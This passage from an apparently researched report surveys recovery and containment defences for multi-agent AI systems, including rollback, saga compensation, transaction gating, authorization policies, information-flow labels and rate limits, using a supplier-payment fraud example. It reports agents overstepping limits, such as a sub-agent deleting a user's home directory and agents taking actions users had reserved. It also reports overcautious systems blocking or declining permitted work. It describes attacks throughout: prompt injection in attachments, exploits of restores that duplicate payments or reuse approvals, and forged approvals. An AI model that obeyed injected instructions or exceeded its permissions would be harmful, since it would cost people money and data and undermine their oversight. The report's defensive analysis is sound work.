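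It is hard to say how common irreversible actions are. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible and 31 (15%) restorable. These ratings are drafts, and they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, agreeing with 75 and moving 67 to a more serious class.

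### The chance of a complete clean-up

The company has to find every process that used a false number and then repair it. Suppose that it succeeds with any one process with probability 0.95, and that success with one has no bearing on success with another. It then cleans two processes with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For n processes:

Pr(all clean) = 0.95ⁿ

If a company has a 95% chance of cleaning each dependent process, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of cleaning all of them is 60% with ten processes and 36% with twenty. To have a 90% chance of cleaning all twenty, it would need to succeed with each one about 99.5% of the time.

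The 0.95 is an assumption, and it is doubtful that the misses are independent. The same search may find every process that stored the account number and miss every process that stored a paraphrase, so the misses would come in clusters. In the extreme case, the company cleans either all the processes or none, and the probability of a complete clean-up is 0.95 however many there are. If staff have time for only so many repairs, misses can instead be less likely to occur together, because repairing one process leaves less time for another. If two misses never occur together, the probability of a complete clean-up falls to 0.50 for ten processes and to zero for twenty. The average number of processes missed is the same in all these cases, at 0.5 out of ten and 1 out of twenty.

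The harm from missing one item in a clean-up depends on what that item connects to. An overlooked report that nobody reads does little damage, but an overlooked agent that writes to the register, like the tidying agent described earlier, can undo the whole clean-up.

Complete provenance records improve the odds by taking the guesswork out of finding the processes. Suppose that the 0.95 consists of a 0.96 chance of finding a process and a 0.99 chance of repairing it once found. With complete records, the first figure becomes 1 and only the second still counts:

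| Dependent processes | All clean without complete records | All clean with complete records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Complete records help much less if repair is the hard part. With a 0.99 chance of finding each process and a 0.96 chance of repairing it, they would raise the chance of repairing all twenty processes only from 0.36 to 0.44. Investigators can use provenance records to find a lender that received a false report, but the lender may still refuse to reverse its decision.

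The records also have to be nearly complete to help this much, because a gap hides everything beyond it. If the company records each handover with probability 0.95, it can trace a process four handovers from A with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Gaps close to the source or at a busy agent hide the most. Without a record of what E read, the company can't trace any of the 24 reports back to the register, while a missing record at one lender hides only what that lender did.

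## Software for rolling back and compensating agent actions

Companies often need to undo their agents' actions. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a business survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. There is little research on how to do this. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents' stored information and found that 269 deal with retrieval, while only 27 provide any rollback mechanism. These mechanisms do different things: correct a stored fact, unwind a half-finished task or reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Reversing outside effects is rarer still. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counts 452 separate safeguards in the literature, of which 2 are for recovery.

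Developers have tried four main approaches: restoring a snapshot, running compensating actions in reverse order, holding an action back until it is safe to release, and working out how to undo an action before allowing it.

### Restoring a snapshot

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built software that lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point and try again:

1. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves the agent's context together with the files in its workspace.
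2. When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it picks an earlier snapshot from a list that summarises what happened after each one.
3. The agent writes a note on what it learned from the failed attempt.
4. The software restores the context and the files, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed, and the run ended if it failed the same one five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, agents completed 62.2% of the tasks without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The researchers also took 50 failed runs and continued each from the same point, both with and without the ability to rewind. Agents recovered in 30% of cases when they could rewind and 8% when they could not.

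In one task, the agent had to repair software and catalogue files, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite those six. An agent that carried on without rewinding made new broken files that didn't match the originals. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, keeping its finished repairs, and used the right setting.

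The context and the files have to be restored together. When the researchers restored only the context, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for agents that never rewound. The supplier-payment company could make the same mistake by restoring agent B but not the register.

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it could restore Agent D's notes but could not reverse any of its 48 payments to the attacker. It also relies on outside checks to show that a task is going badly. In the engineering tasks, the agent received a message each time it failed, but Agent A receives no such message when it passes on a false account number.

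### Compensating in reverse order

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to handle database jobs that take too long to run as one transaction. A saga splits the job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits on its own, and pairs every step with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If the fourth step fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a travel system that has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a train would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The drawback is that other processes can see and use each step's result before the saga has finished.

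*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted the idea to teams of agents. A language model writes the compensating actions, which programmers used to write by hand. The system records which steps depend on which, and a separate validation agent checks each output before the system commits it. If a check fails, the system finds the affected steps and compensates for them in reverse order.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems in March 2025, alongside models that are now well out of date. In one problem, a family has to coordinate flights, driving and cooking for a six o'clock dinner, but one flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and delayed dinner until 6:30. This is a good test of whether a system keeps track of its constraints when plans change, but it provides little evidence about undoing real actions.

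*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a conventional program handles recovery and leaves as little of it as possible to the language model. The program logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it and looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log, compensates for every step, and reports to the agent what happened. It looks for each compensating action in the developer's settings and then in the tool's description, which for a flight-booking tool can include the name of the tool that cancels flights. If it finds nothing, it queries a language model.

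The evaluation compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an agent with no recovery software. It used customer-service tasks in three industries and some harder problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In one of the harder problems, the agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two.

| Test | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
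|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail tasks | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom tasks | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Group booking | 0 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs |

In the customer-service tasks, a system could also succeed by declining the job and leaving no unwanted changes behind. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM did this nearly every time and completed only 2% of them, while RAC completed 99%.

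Perera and colleagues report that RAC improves time and token use on complex problems by 1.5 to 8 times or more compared with recovery methods that rely on a language model. An earlier conference abstract for the same work put the gain at ten times or more. Even the lower range needs some caution, because SagaLLM's published code failed when the researchers ran it, so they compared RAC with a version they had repaired. They also ran each of the harder problems only three times. When they switched to a stronger model, RAC failed the group booking in all three runs.

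One of two weaknesses in RAC that would matter to the supplier-payment company is that it assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. The researchers chose this rule because nothing can "unprint" a line of text, and raising an alarm each time would interrupt ordinary work. But the rule also makes RAC treat an irreversible payment like a harmless lookup.

RAC's other weakness is that it starts only when something fails, such as when a tool returns an error or doesn't respond in time. All 48 of D's false payments succeed, so they wouldn't trigger it. WSO2, the software company that employs most of the researchers, acknowledges that RAC doesn't detect this kind of failure, although it can work with other software that does.

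### Holding an action back until it is safe

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and tools and groups related tool calls into a transaction. Reversible changes, such as a hotel reservation, run at once, and the software compensates for them if the transaction aborts. No compensating action can take back an email, so the software queues irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, to keep them from going out too early. It tells the agent that its request is in the queue.

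When the agent has finished, the orchestrator seals the transaction so that nothing more can join it. The software then has to make sure that no earlier work could still change what the transaction relied on. It gives each transaction T a place in the order of work, e(T). For each resource r, such as an entry in the supplier register, it also keeps a frontier, which reaches a given place only when all earlier work on that resource has finished. The software releases the transaction when

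frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

If B's update to a supplier's entry is number 7 and D's payment to that supplier is number 8, the payment waits for the update to finish. If the update changes an account number that D has already read, the software aborts the payment instead of sending money to the old account.

To test recovery, the researchers made tool calls fail at random while an agent handled customer requests for an online shop. When each call had a 30% chance of failing, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with Atomix without leaving duplicates or other residue. Restoring a snapshot and replaying the steps worked about as well (16 of 30), while the other methods succeeded on 0% to 7% of tasks.

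A second test brought out the advantage of the gate. An agent prepared an email and then had to abandon the job for one of five reasons, such as a tool failure or a timeout. The researchers ran each case 100 times and counted the emails that got out anyway:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent (of 500) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Snapshot and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
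| Atomix with email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't stop all the unwanted ones by blocking everything. Two older methods also stopped every unwanted email, but they needed about two to three times as much code per tool as Atomix.

The last row shows that Atomix depends on developers labeling actions correctly. If a developer marks email as an ordinary action, Atomix won't hold the message back. It also can't help if an agent can reach the tool without going through Atomix. And when one transaction contains two irreversible actions, the first may already have taken effect when the second fails.

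### Working out the way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check whether an action can be undone before they let an agent take it. A person first writes a table of which actions reverse which others and how well. An exact reversal scores at or near 1, a reversal with some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. When the agent proposes a change, the program searches the table for a sequence of steps that would undo it, given the current state of the database. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

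score = min(score of step 1, …, score of step n)

A sequence with steps that score 1, 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.7. The program blocks any action whose sequence is incomplete or scores below 0.80.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models in three kinds of customer service, with 150 runs for each combination. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, it usually lowered scores. One model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because POLAR kept refusing returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to request.

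Even the airline gains may not have come from POLAR's search for ways to undo changes. The airline table contains no exact reversals, so a version that accepted only those blocked nearly every change. It still raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. An agent that makes many mistakes may do better when it does less. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

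At the supplier-payment company, POLAR would give every outgoing payment a score of 0 and block it, even if the account was genuine. Its scores might be more useful for choosing which actions a person should confirm. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user, but they have no reliable results for it.

### When restoring an agent does the damage

A restored agent may pay the same invoice twice, as D did in the earlier example, and an attacker can cause this. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and sends the money. It then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, which sends back a garbled reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a snapshot from before the payment, and the agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank recognises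 repeated requests by their reference numbers, so it treats this one as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

This protection works for ordinary programs because they retry with exactly the same request. A language model's request can differ on a retry, even at settings meant to make its output repeatable. In a test with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents paid twice, while none of the ten agents that ran without a restore did.

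Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found reports of problems with side effects in all of them, including duplicate emails and repeated charges. None guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

The researchers propose an effect log, in which a program between the agent and its tools would record every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the program would return the old response without acting again. If the recipient or amount had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new line of work. This should also stop D from repeating its payment in two instalments. But the researchers have not yet tested the remedy, and the comparing model could make mistakes or be misled by an attacker's wording.

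A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. An employee could get a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, rewind the agent to the moment after the approval, and have it delete another customer's data instead. In the tests, this worked both times that the receiving service checked only whether the approval was genuine, and failed whenever the service kept a list of used approvals.

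Wu and colleagues show that a restore can combine facts that were never true at the same time. They gave an agent a malicious skill and asked it to clean malware out of some code before release. The agent removed the malware, scanned the clean code and recorded that the code had passed. The skill then caused an error, and the user restored the files to their state before the clean-up. The agent still had the record of the passing scan, so it released the malware as verified code. Nobody had tampered with the snapshot or the scan. In two other frameworks, the researchers used restores to forward a user's real mail without permission and to make two payments under one approval.

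### Tests with an attacker

The recovery systems themselves have mostly faced accidents:

| System | What the researchers tested | Deliberate compromise? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Engineering tasks that went wrong | No |
| SagaLLM | Plans disrupted by events such as a late flight | No |
| RAC | Tool failures, some of them unannounced | No |
| Atomix | Random tool failures, timeouts and conflicts between agents | No |
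| POLAR | Ordinary customer-service tasks | No |
| ACRFence | Attacks on agents without the effect log | Yes, but not against the remedy |

Good results against accidents may not hold for attacks. A crash is usually visible and happens at a random time, but an attacker can choose the time, as Bob did, and can target the information that recovery depends on.

An attacker could exploit each approach. RAC may ask a language model to take the details for a compensating action from earlier tool outputs, so a forged output might send a refund to the wrong account. AgentRewind carries the agent's note from the abandoned attempt into the restored context, and a compromised agent could copy the injected instruction into that note. A snapshot may already contain the instruction. Even among the 95 failed runs described earlier, restoring an agent's own snapshot would have been enough in only 35.

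A few researchers have tested recovery after deliberate attacks. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of backups against eight attacks on the information that agents store about themselves. Backups that the agent could reach were enough after ordinary corruption, but not after an attack that also destroyed the backups. Copies in protected storage allowed an exact restoration in all eight cases. Where a company keeps its backups therefore matters more than which program restores them. Each restoration also erased the one legitimate update made since the backup. If an agent had worked for eight hours since its last backup, the loss could be much larger.

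Protected storage keeps a snapshot from changing, but the company still has to find one from before the attack. *ElephantAgent* (2026) planted an instruction in material that an agent read, then had GPT-6 Astra search a verified record of the run for the first step where the instruction appeared. The model identified the right step in all ten trials, and the system restored the latest snapshot from before that step. This is encouraging, although the instruction entered at the same step each time. A similar search at the supplier-payment company might find the hostile paragraph in A's attachment. It would be much less likely to find the problem in D's records, which contain a false number but no instruction.

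*PropGuard* (2026) describes how to repair several agents after an attack. A language model cleans up the state of the agent where the attack entered and writes a new response for that agent, and the system then replays the later steps from that response. This could correct the register and C's approvals. But replaying D's step would send new payments without recovering the old ones from the attacker's account.

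### Delayed release and the false payments

Delayed release is the most promising of the four approaches for the 48 false payments because it acts before the money has gone. But if the supplier-payment company had put Atomix between D and the bank, all 48 payments would still have gone out. B's updates commit normally, C approves the invoices, and D finishes without an error, so nothing triggers an abort. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately leave the user to decide whether a transaction's content is correct, and they provide a place for a custom check just before release.

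The company could use that check to hold any payment to a newly changed account until a clerk has confirmed the account number with the supplier. All 48 false payments would then stay in the queue. Payments based on the 24 genuine changes would wait only until the clerk had called those suppliers. As calculated earlier, the calls would take one clerk a whole day.

A cheaper option is to hold every payment for a fixed time. D makes six false payments an hour, so if the company discovers the fraud after *t* hours and holds each payment for *h* hours, the number that get out is

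6 × (t − h), or zero if h is at least t.

With an eight-hour detection delay, a four-hour hold reduces the number from 48 to 24, and an eight-hour hold reduces it to zero. The same hold on E's reports would keep all 24 from reaching the lenders. But every supplier gets paid later, including the great majority whose details never changed.

The hold helps only if someone discovers the fraud while the payments are still waiting. The company also needs provenance records to tell which queued payments rely on a number that came from A after the attack began. Without them, it would have to cancel the whole queue or check every payment by hand.

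## Isolation and authorization between agents

Holding a payment gives people time to discover a fraud, but the company can also limit what a misled agent can do. It does this at an authorization boundary, a point where software outside the AI model decides whether a proposed action is permitted. The software applies fixed rules to the action, so the wording of an injected paragraph doesn't affect the decision. This works well against actions the company never wants an agent to take, but much less well when the company normally wants the action, such as paying a supplier, and only the facts behind it are false.

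### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving each program only the rights its job requires. At the supplier-payment company, Agent A could read mail and write notes, B could change bank details in the register, and D could pay from one account. If D used the finance director's login instead, an attacker who influenced D might also be able to change contracts.

Broad access rights are dangerous even without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory. A sub-agent with access to the whole file system deleted most of the user's home directory. If the sub-agent had only had access to the project directory, the same mistake could have destroyed at most that project.

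Separate credentials let the company withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others. The six agencies' guidance recommends a cryptographically verified identity and short-lived credentials for each agent, CyberScoop reports. According to TechInformed, the guidance also tells operators to keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. These measures keep out impostors and soon make stolen credentials useless. They wouldn't stop the 48 false payments, because D's credentials are genuine and D would renew them.

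*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent delegating work pass on narrower rights than its own, and that the receiving agent also apply its own policy. The results depend on who narrows the rights. Xu and colleagues tested this on 600 office tasks without an attacker. In each task, the user reserved some actions for later approval, for example by asking for a batch of vendor payments to be prepared but not issued. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, teams under a supervisor in 11.7%, and teams with three levels of hierarchy in 19.8%.

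The study compared two remedies. In the first, each agent passed on a list of permissions that it could narrow but not widen. This prevented every unauthorized action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the required steps that agents attempted and lowered task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need, so they removed too many permissions. In the second, a separate program checked every action against permissions derived from the user's original request. This reduced unauthorized actions with every set of models, though not to zero, and lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall. The test automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a person reviewing those requests might have stopped some of the remaining violations.

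### A workflow with a compromised reviewer

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outside check still works when an attacker controls the agent that reviews actions. In their workflow, a supervisor (an ordinary program) passed each task to a researcher, then to a validator that approved or rejected it, and finally to an executor that carried out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds.

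Before acting, the executor could make two checks:

1. The approval had to carry a token, a code computed with a secret signing key and valid for one use on one task.
2. A separate policy program had to confirm that the proposed action was permitted on the records involved, whatever the validator had concluded.

The first attack, which the researchers call memory poisoning, replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. The executor carried out the unsafe action in all 72 unsafe trials when both checks were off, and in none when both were on. Every safe task still went through with both checks on.

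The validator remained compromised throughout. Safin and colleagues report a Judgment Bypass Rate, the share of unsafe trials under attack in which the validator's real review was skipped or overridden. It was 100% with and without the checks. A company that counted only harmful actions would find none and might never learn that the validator's review was being bypassed. However, the 100% follows from the design, because the routine never consulted a model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to compromise a real validator.

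The experiment compared four setups against an attacker who held the signing key: neither check, the token alone, the policy alone, and both. The token alone was no better than neither check, while the policy alone worked as well as both together. Anyone with the key can sign, so a valid signature shows that the approval came from a key holder but doesn't show that the action is allowed. Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, but the experiment didn't test that case. The comparison also used only one seed.

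In the main tests, the policy used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results, so it could hardly fail. They then repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, and the executor again carried out no unsafe action. This is better evidence, although the same team wrote the tasks and the list. The list considered only the type of action and the records involved, yet it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. Every unsafe task could therefore be recognised from those two things, but a payment to a forged account number could not.

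### When the reviewer blocks legitimate work

In the second attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval. The validator never approved an unsafe task, even with the checks off, but it blocked 49.1% of legitimate tasks (53 of 108) with the checks on and 59.3% with them off. The checks can't explain this difference because they only apply after the validator has approved something.

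In the next test, a filter called the Observer sat between the researcher and the validator. Like the message screening described earlier, it edited messages before the next agent read them, removing any claim that someone had already approved the task. False blocking fell to 7.4% (8 of 108). The validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks (3 of 72), and the policy stopped all three. The filter made the validator much more useful but slightly less safe, which is a reasonable trade only if a policy can stop the unsafe tasks that the validator approves.

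These rates are less certain than the results for the policy. With the checks on and no filter, the 95% confidence interval for false blocking ran from 28% to 70%. The fabricated approval was blatant, so the filter would probably miss an attacker's subtler claims more often. All the results come from one model, Gemma 4, in one workflow.

### Valid signatures on a false claim

The company could require several signatures so that one stolen key isn't enough. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, call the number of signers that an attacker must control the "authority cut". If 𝒬ₓ is the list of signer groups that can authorize action x, the cut is the size of the smallest group:

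κ(x) = min |Q|, for Q in 𝒬ₓ

The cut is 1 if any single signer can approve a payment and 2 if any two of three must sign.

The tests used simulated tasks, such as paying a reimbursement that nobody had really approved. When the approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super requested the forbidden action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, but the software guarding the tool carried out none of the requests. In a separate test with Llama, the attacker controlled enough signers to produce a valid approval, and every false claim was accepted. Requiring extra signatures can also block justified actions. Under a rule requiring two of three signatures, Claude Sonnet 5 took the action in only 0.8% of cases where it was justified.

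The formula assumes that honest signers never sign a false claim, but C and a second approver that relied on the same register would both sign one. The formula gives a cut of 2, but the attacker doesn't need to control either signer.

### What a payment policy would catch

Suppose the policy lets D pay only invoices that C has approved, once each, and only to the account in the register. It would treat these actions as follows:

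| Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to pay a supplier itself | Blocked | A has no right to make payments |
| D tries to pay an account named only in an attachment | Blocked | The account is not in the register |
| D tries to pay an invoice again after someone restores it to a snapshot | Blocked | The policy program has recorded the first payment |
| D pays a genuine invoice to a false account in the register | Permitted | The payment meets every condition |

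All 48 false payments are of the last kind. To catch them, the policy must check a fact that the compromised agents can't provide. The earlier rule of confirming changed account numbers with the supplier would work, as long as only a clerk's login can record the confirmation.

Even this rule covers only the route its author had in mind. If A can also announce new suppliers, the attacker could have it announce a fictitious one without changing any existing account number. Yang and colleagues point out that blocking one step doesn't protect a system if another route leads to the same harm. The company should therefore list every way an account number can enter the register and apply the rule to all of them.

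### Fixed fields instead of free text

A company can also restrict what agents can tell each other. A could send B a form with a supplier chosen from a list, an account number and a date, instead of a note in free text. The form would have no field for an injected sentence such as "skip the usual confirmation". Programmers reduced attacks on databases in a similar way, by fixing the structure of a query before inserting the user's text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FAN, a defence that similarly converts agents' incoming messages into a restricted protocol.

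The attacker can still choose any value that a form's field accepts. A yes-or-no field allows two choices, but a field that accepts any valid account number will accept the attacker's. The company is better protected if D can choose only among accounts the company has already confirmed, but then someone has to confirm each new one.

Fields that allow too few options can also cause unintentional errors, as the approval-status field in the simulated sales database may have done. Adding a field for "unconfirmed" would be an easy improvement to the supplier register.

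### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and applies that label to whatever an agent or program produces from it. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Anything produced even partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted, and the authorization boundary can refuse consequential actions based on untrusted data. Ordinary access control only determines whether an agent may use a tool at all, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends using labels in addition to least privilege.

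CaMeL is one of two systems from 2025 that are the usual starting points. In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a fixed program before any model reads outside data. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs. Outside text can then supply a value but can't add a step. Before a value goes to a tool, software checks where it came from and who may receive it. This check matters for payments because a program that correctly pays "the account in the message" would still pay an attacker who had put their own account there.

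FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent plan as it goes:

1. The software labels each result that a tool returns.
2. If a result would make the agent's context untrusted, the software stores it separately and gives the agent only a name for it, such as "message 1".
3. The agent can pass that name to a tool without reading the contents.
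4. If the agent needs information from the contents, a second model without tools reads them and answers in a fixed format.
5. Before any consequential action, a policy program checks the labels.

On AgentDojo, a widely used set of office-style tasks with planted injections, FIDES stopped every attack when its policy check on actions was on. Attacks succeeded when the check was off, so hiding the text was not enough on its own.

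At the supplier-payment company, labels would help only if they stayed with the account number. If the register recorded that a number came from an outside message, the label would still be there when D prepared a payment days later. The policy could then stop all 48 false payments, but it would also stop payments to the 24 genuine new accounts, whose numbers also came from outside messages. Invoices come from outside too, so the policy would stop every payment unless the company decided what makes an invoice trustworthy, such as a match with its own purchase order.

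### Security gained and usefulness lost

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) adds labels to the shell, a program through which agents run text commands, and stores the labels with files so that they last from one session to the next. File changes go into a temporary layer until the policy accepts them. Network requests can't be taken back, so a separate program checks them before they leave.

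The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, each run three times, and on 19 attacks. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output once the injected text reached the model, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists the injection. They compared Flowsh with a simpler labelling system and with three sandboxes, which limit the files and network addresses a program can reach.

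| Set-up | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver | Tasks completed, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 100% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Simple labels | 35.3% | 0% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

When no one could approve exceptions, Flowsh completed more tasks than the other two set-ups that stopped every attack, but far fewer than the lax sandbox. It completed only 6 of 27 runs on tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, and all 24 runs on other tasks. Supplier payments are among the harder tasks because they combine outside messages with the company's financial records.

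With an approver who never made a mistake, Flowsh came within eight percentage points of the lax sandbox and needed less than a fifth of the approvals. In earlier tests, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also found that labels reduced human decisions, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 at the same completion rate. Much of the practical value of labels may therefore come from showing which few actions need a person's attention.

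Open-ended tasks are harder for CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. But *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this, for example because a website requires the agent to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, whereas GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%.

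The models were old, and the researchers told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed a possible way past a block. But newer models wouldn't solve the main problem, because a program written in advance can't include a step nobody foresaw. A supplier-payment workflow repeats the same few steps, so it should lose much less than an agent that shops or manages software projects.

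Narisetty and colleagues also warn that researchers have mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of attacks. Twelve defences that rely on the model to resist injections had also looked strong on such lists, but attackers who adapted to them broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In the team's own test of Progent, which restricts each use of a tool with written rules, the success rate of attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. That test covered only one small model and one kind of attack. The test of Flowsh partly addresses the concern about fixed lists by giving the attacker complete control of the model, but an attacker could still look for actions that the policy permits or data with the wrong label.

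### Separate compartments

A compartment keeps an agent's files, memory and network access separate from those of other agents. The sandbox results show that it is hard to decide in advance what an agent should be allowed to access. The standard sandbox allowed commonly used websites and protected important settings files, but one attack succeeded by writing to a settings file it didn't protect. The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but agents running in it completed fewer than half of the office tasks and only 1.9% of runs on a separate set of 89 command-line tasks.

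Compartments are more promising when the work divides naturally. The supplier-payment company could start a new copy of A for each message, with no memory of earlier messages, and have ordinary software fill in the supplier's name from the sender's verified address. The hostile paragraph could then affect only the record of the supplier whose message contained it. The damage from that message would fall from 96 items over eight hours to four items: one false record, two payments and one report. An attacker could send more messages, but would need access to another supplier's mailbox to corrupt that supplier's record.

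The company would lose whatever A had learned from earlier messages, such as how a supplier lays out its letters. That loss seems small compared with the protection when the task is reading separate supplier messages. Flowsh has a similar drawback, because it ends every process when a command finishes. In the command-line tests, 21 of its 86 failures came from tasks that needed a program to keep running in the background.

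### Rate limits and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If the company allows L payments an hour to newly changed accounts, at most L × t can go out in t hours, whatever the agents conclude. Suppose the genuine changes also lead to two payments each, so that D prepares 12 payments an hour to changed accounts, half of them false. If the limit is four an hour and false payments are as likely to go out as genuine ones, about 16 false payments would go out in eight hours instead of 48. But 64 payments would be waiting by then, about 32 of them genuine. The limit avoids long delays to genuine payments only if normal traffic stays below it.

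A cap on the total value of payments to changed accounts would limit the loss more directly, since 16 payments can still be very large. It would also delay payments to legitimate suppliers once the cap was reached.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a security company's guide to cascading failures, recommends circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that acts. A breaker that counts failures would stop the repeated attempts in the earlier loan example, but not the false payments, which all succeed. A breaker that looks for unusual volume would miss them too, since bank-detail changes stay at their usual six an hour. To catch them, a breaker would need a signal such as several suppliers moving to the same account. There seems to be little measured evidence on how well rate limits or circuit breakers contain a compromise of agents, so the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic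 and experience with ordinary software.

### Delay, blocked work and upkeep

The checks are fairly fast. Flowsh took 0.4 to 1 second per command, compared with less than 0.1 second for the lax sandbox. Whole tasks used 17% to 55% more tokens and took 17% to 34% longer, a delay that hardly matters for a payment due in thirty days.

Blocked work is a bigger problem because somebody has to investigate it or a supplier goes unpaid. It also puts pressure on staff to loosen the rules. They would feel much less pressure if the policy covered only new accounts than if it treated every outside message as suspect.

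Someone also has to keep the rules up to date as agents get new tools and new work. Progent completed only 3% to 25% of the open-ended tasks, depending on the model, which Li and colleagues attribute to its difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools. Mistakes can also make a policy too loose. *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has its own policy, the security guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but a forgotten label would then block legitimate work.

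AI could take over some of this upkeep. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a separate agent wrote the permissions from the user's request and a list of available tools. Those permissions distinguished required actions from reserved ones with 97.7% to 99.2% accuracy, but the requests stated their limits explicitly and nobody attacked the system. A company that let an agent write its payment policy would still need a person to check the rules about new bank accounts.

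## Where human approval limits the spread

People can check individual outputs as well as the rules. At a human checkpoint, software holds an output, shows a person evidence about it, and releases or rejects it as that person decides. The supplier-payment company could hold each new account number this way before Agent B writes it to the register. No later process could use the number until the reviewer approved it, so a false one could get through only if the reviewer made a mistake. But such mistakes can be very common. In the largest test so far with planted dangerous requests, people caught fewer than one in seven.

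### Where to put the checkpoint

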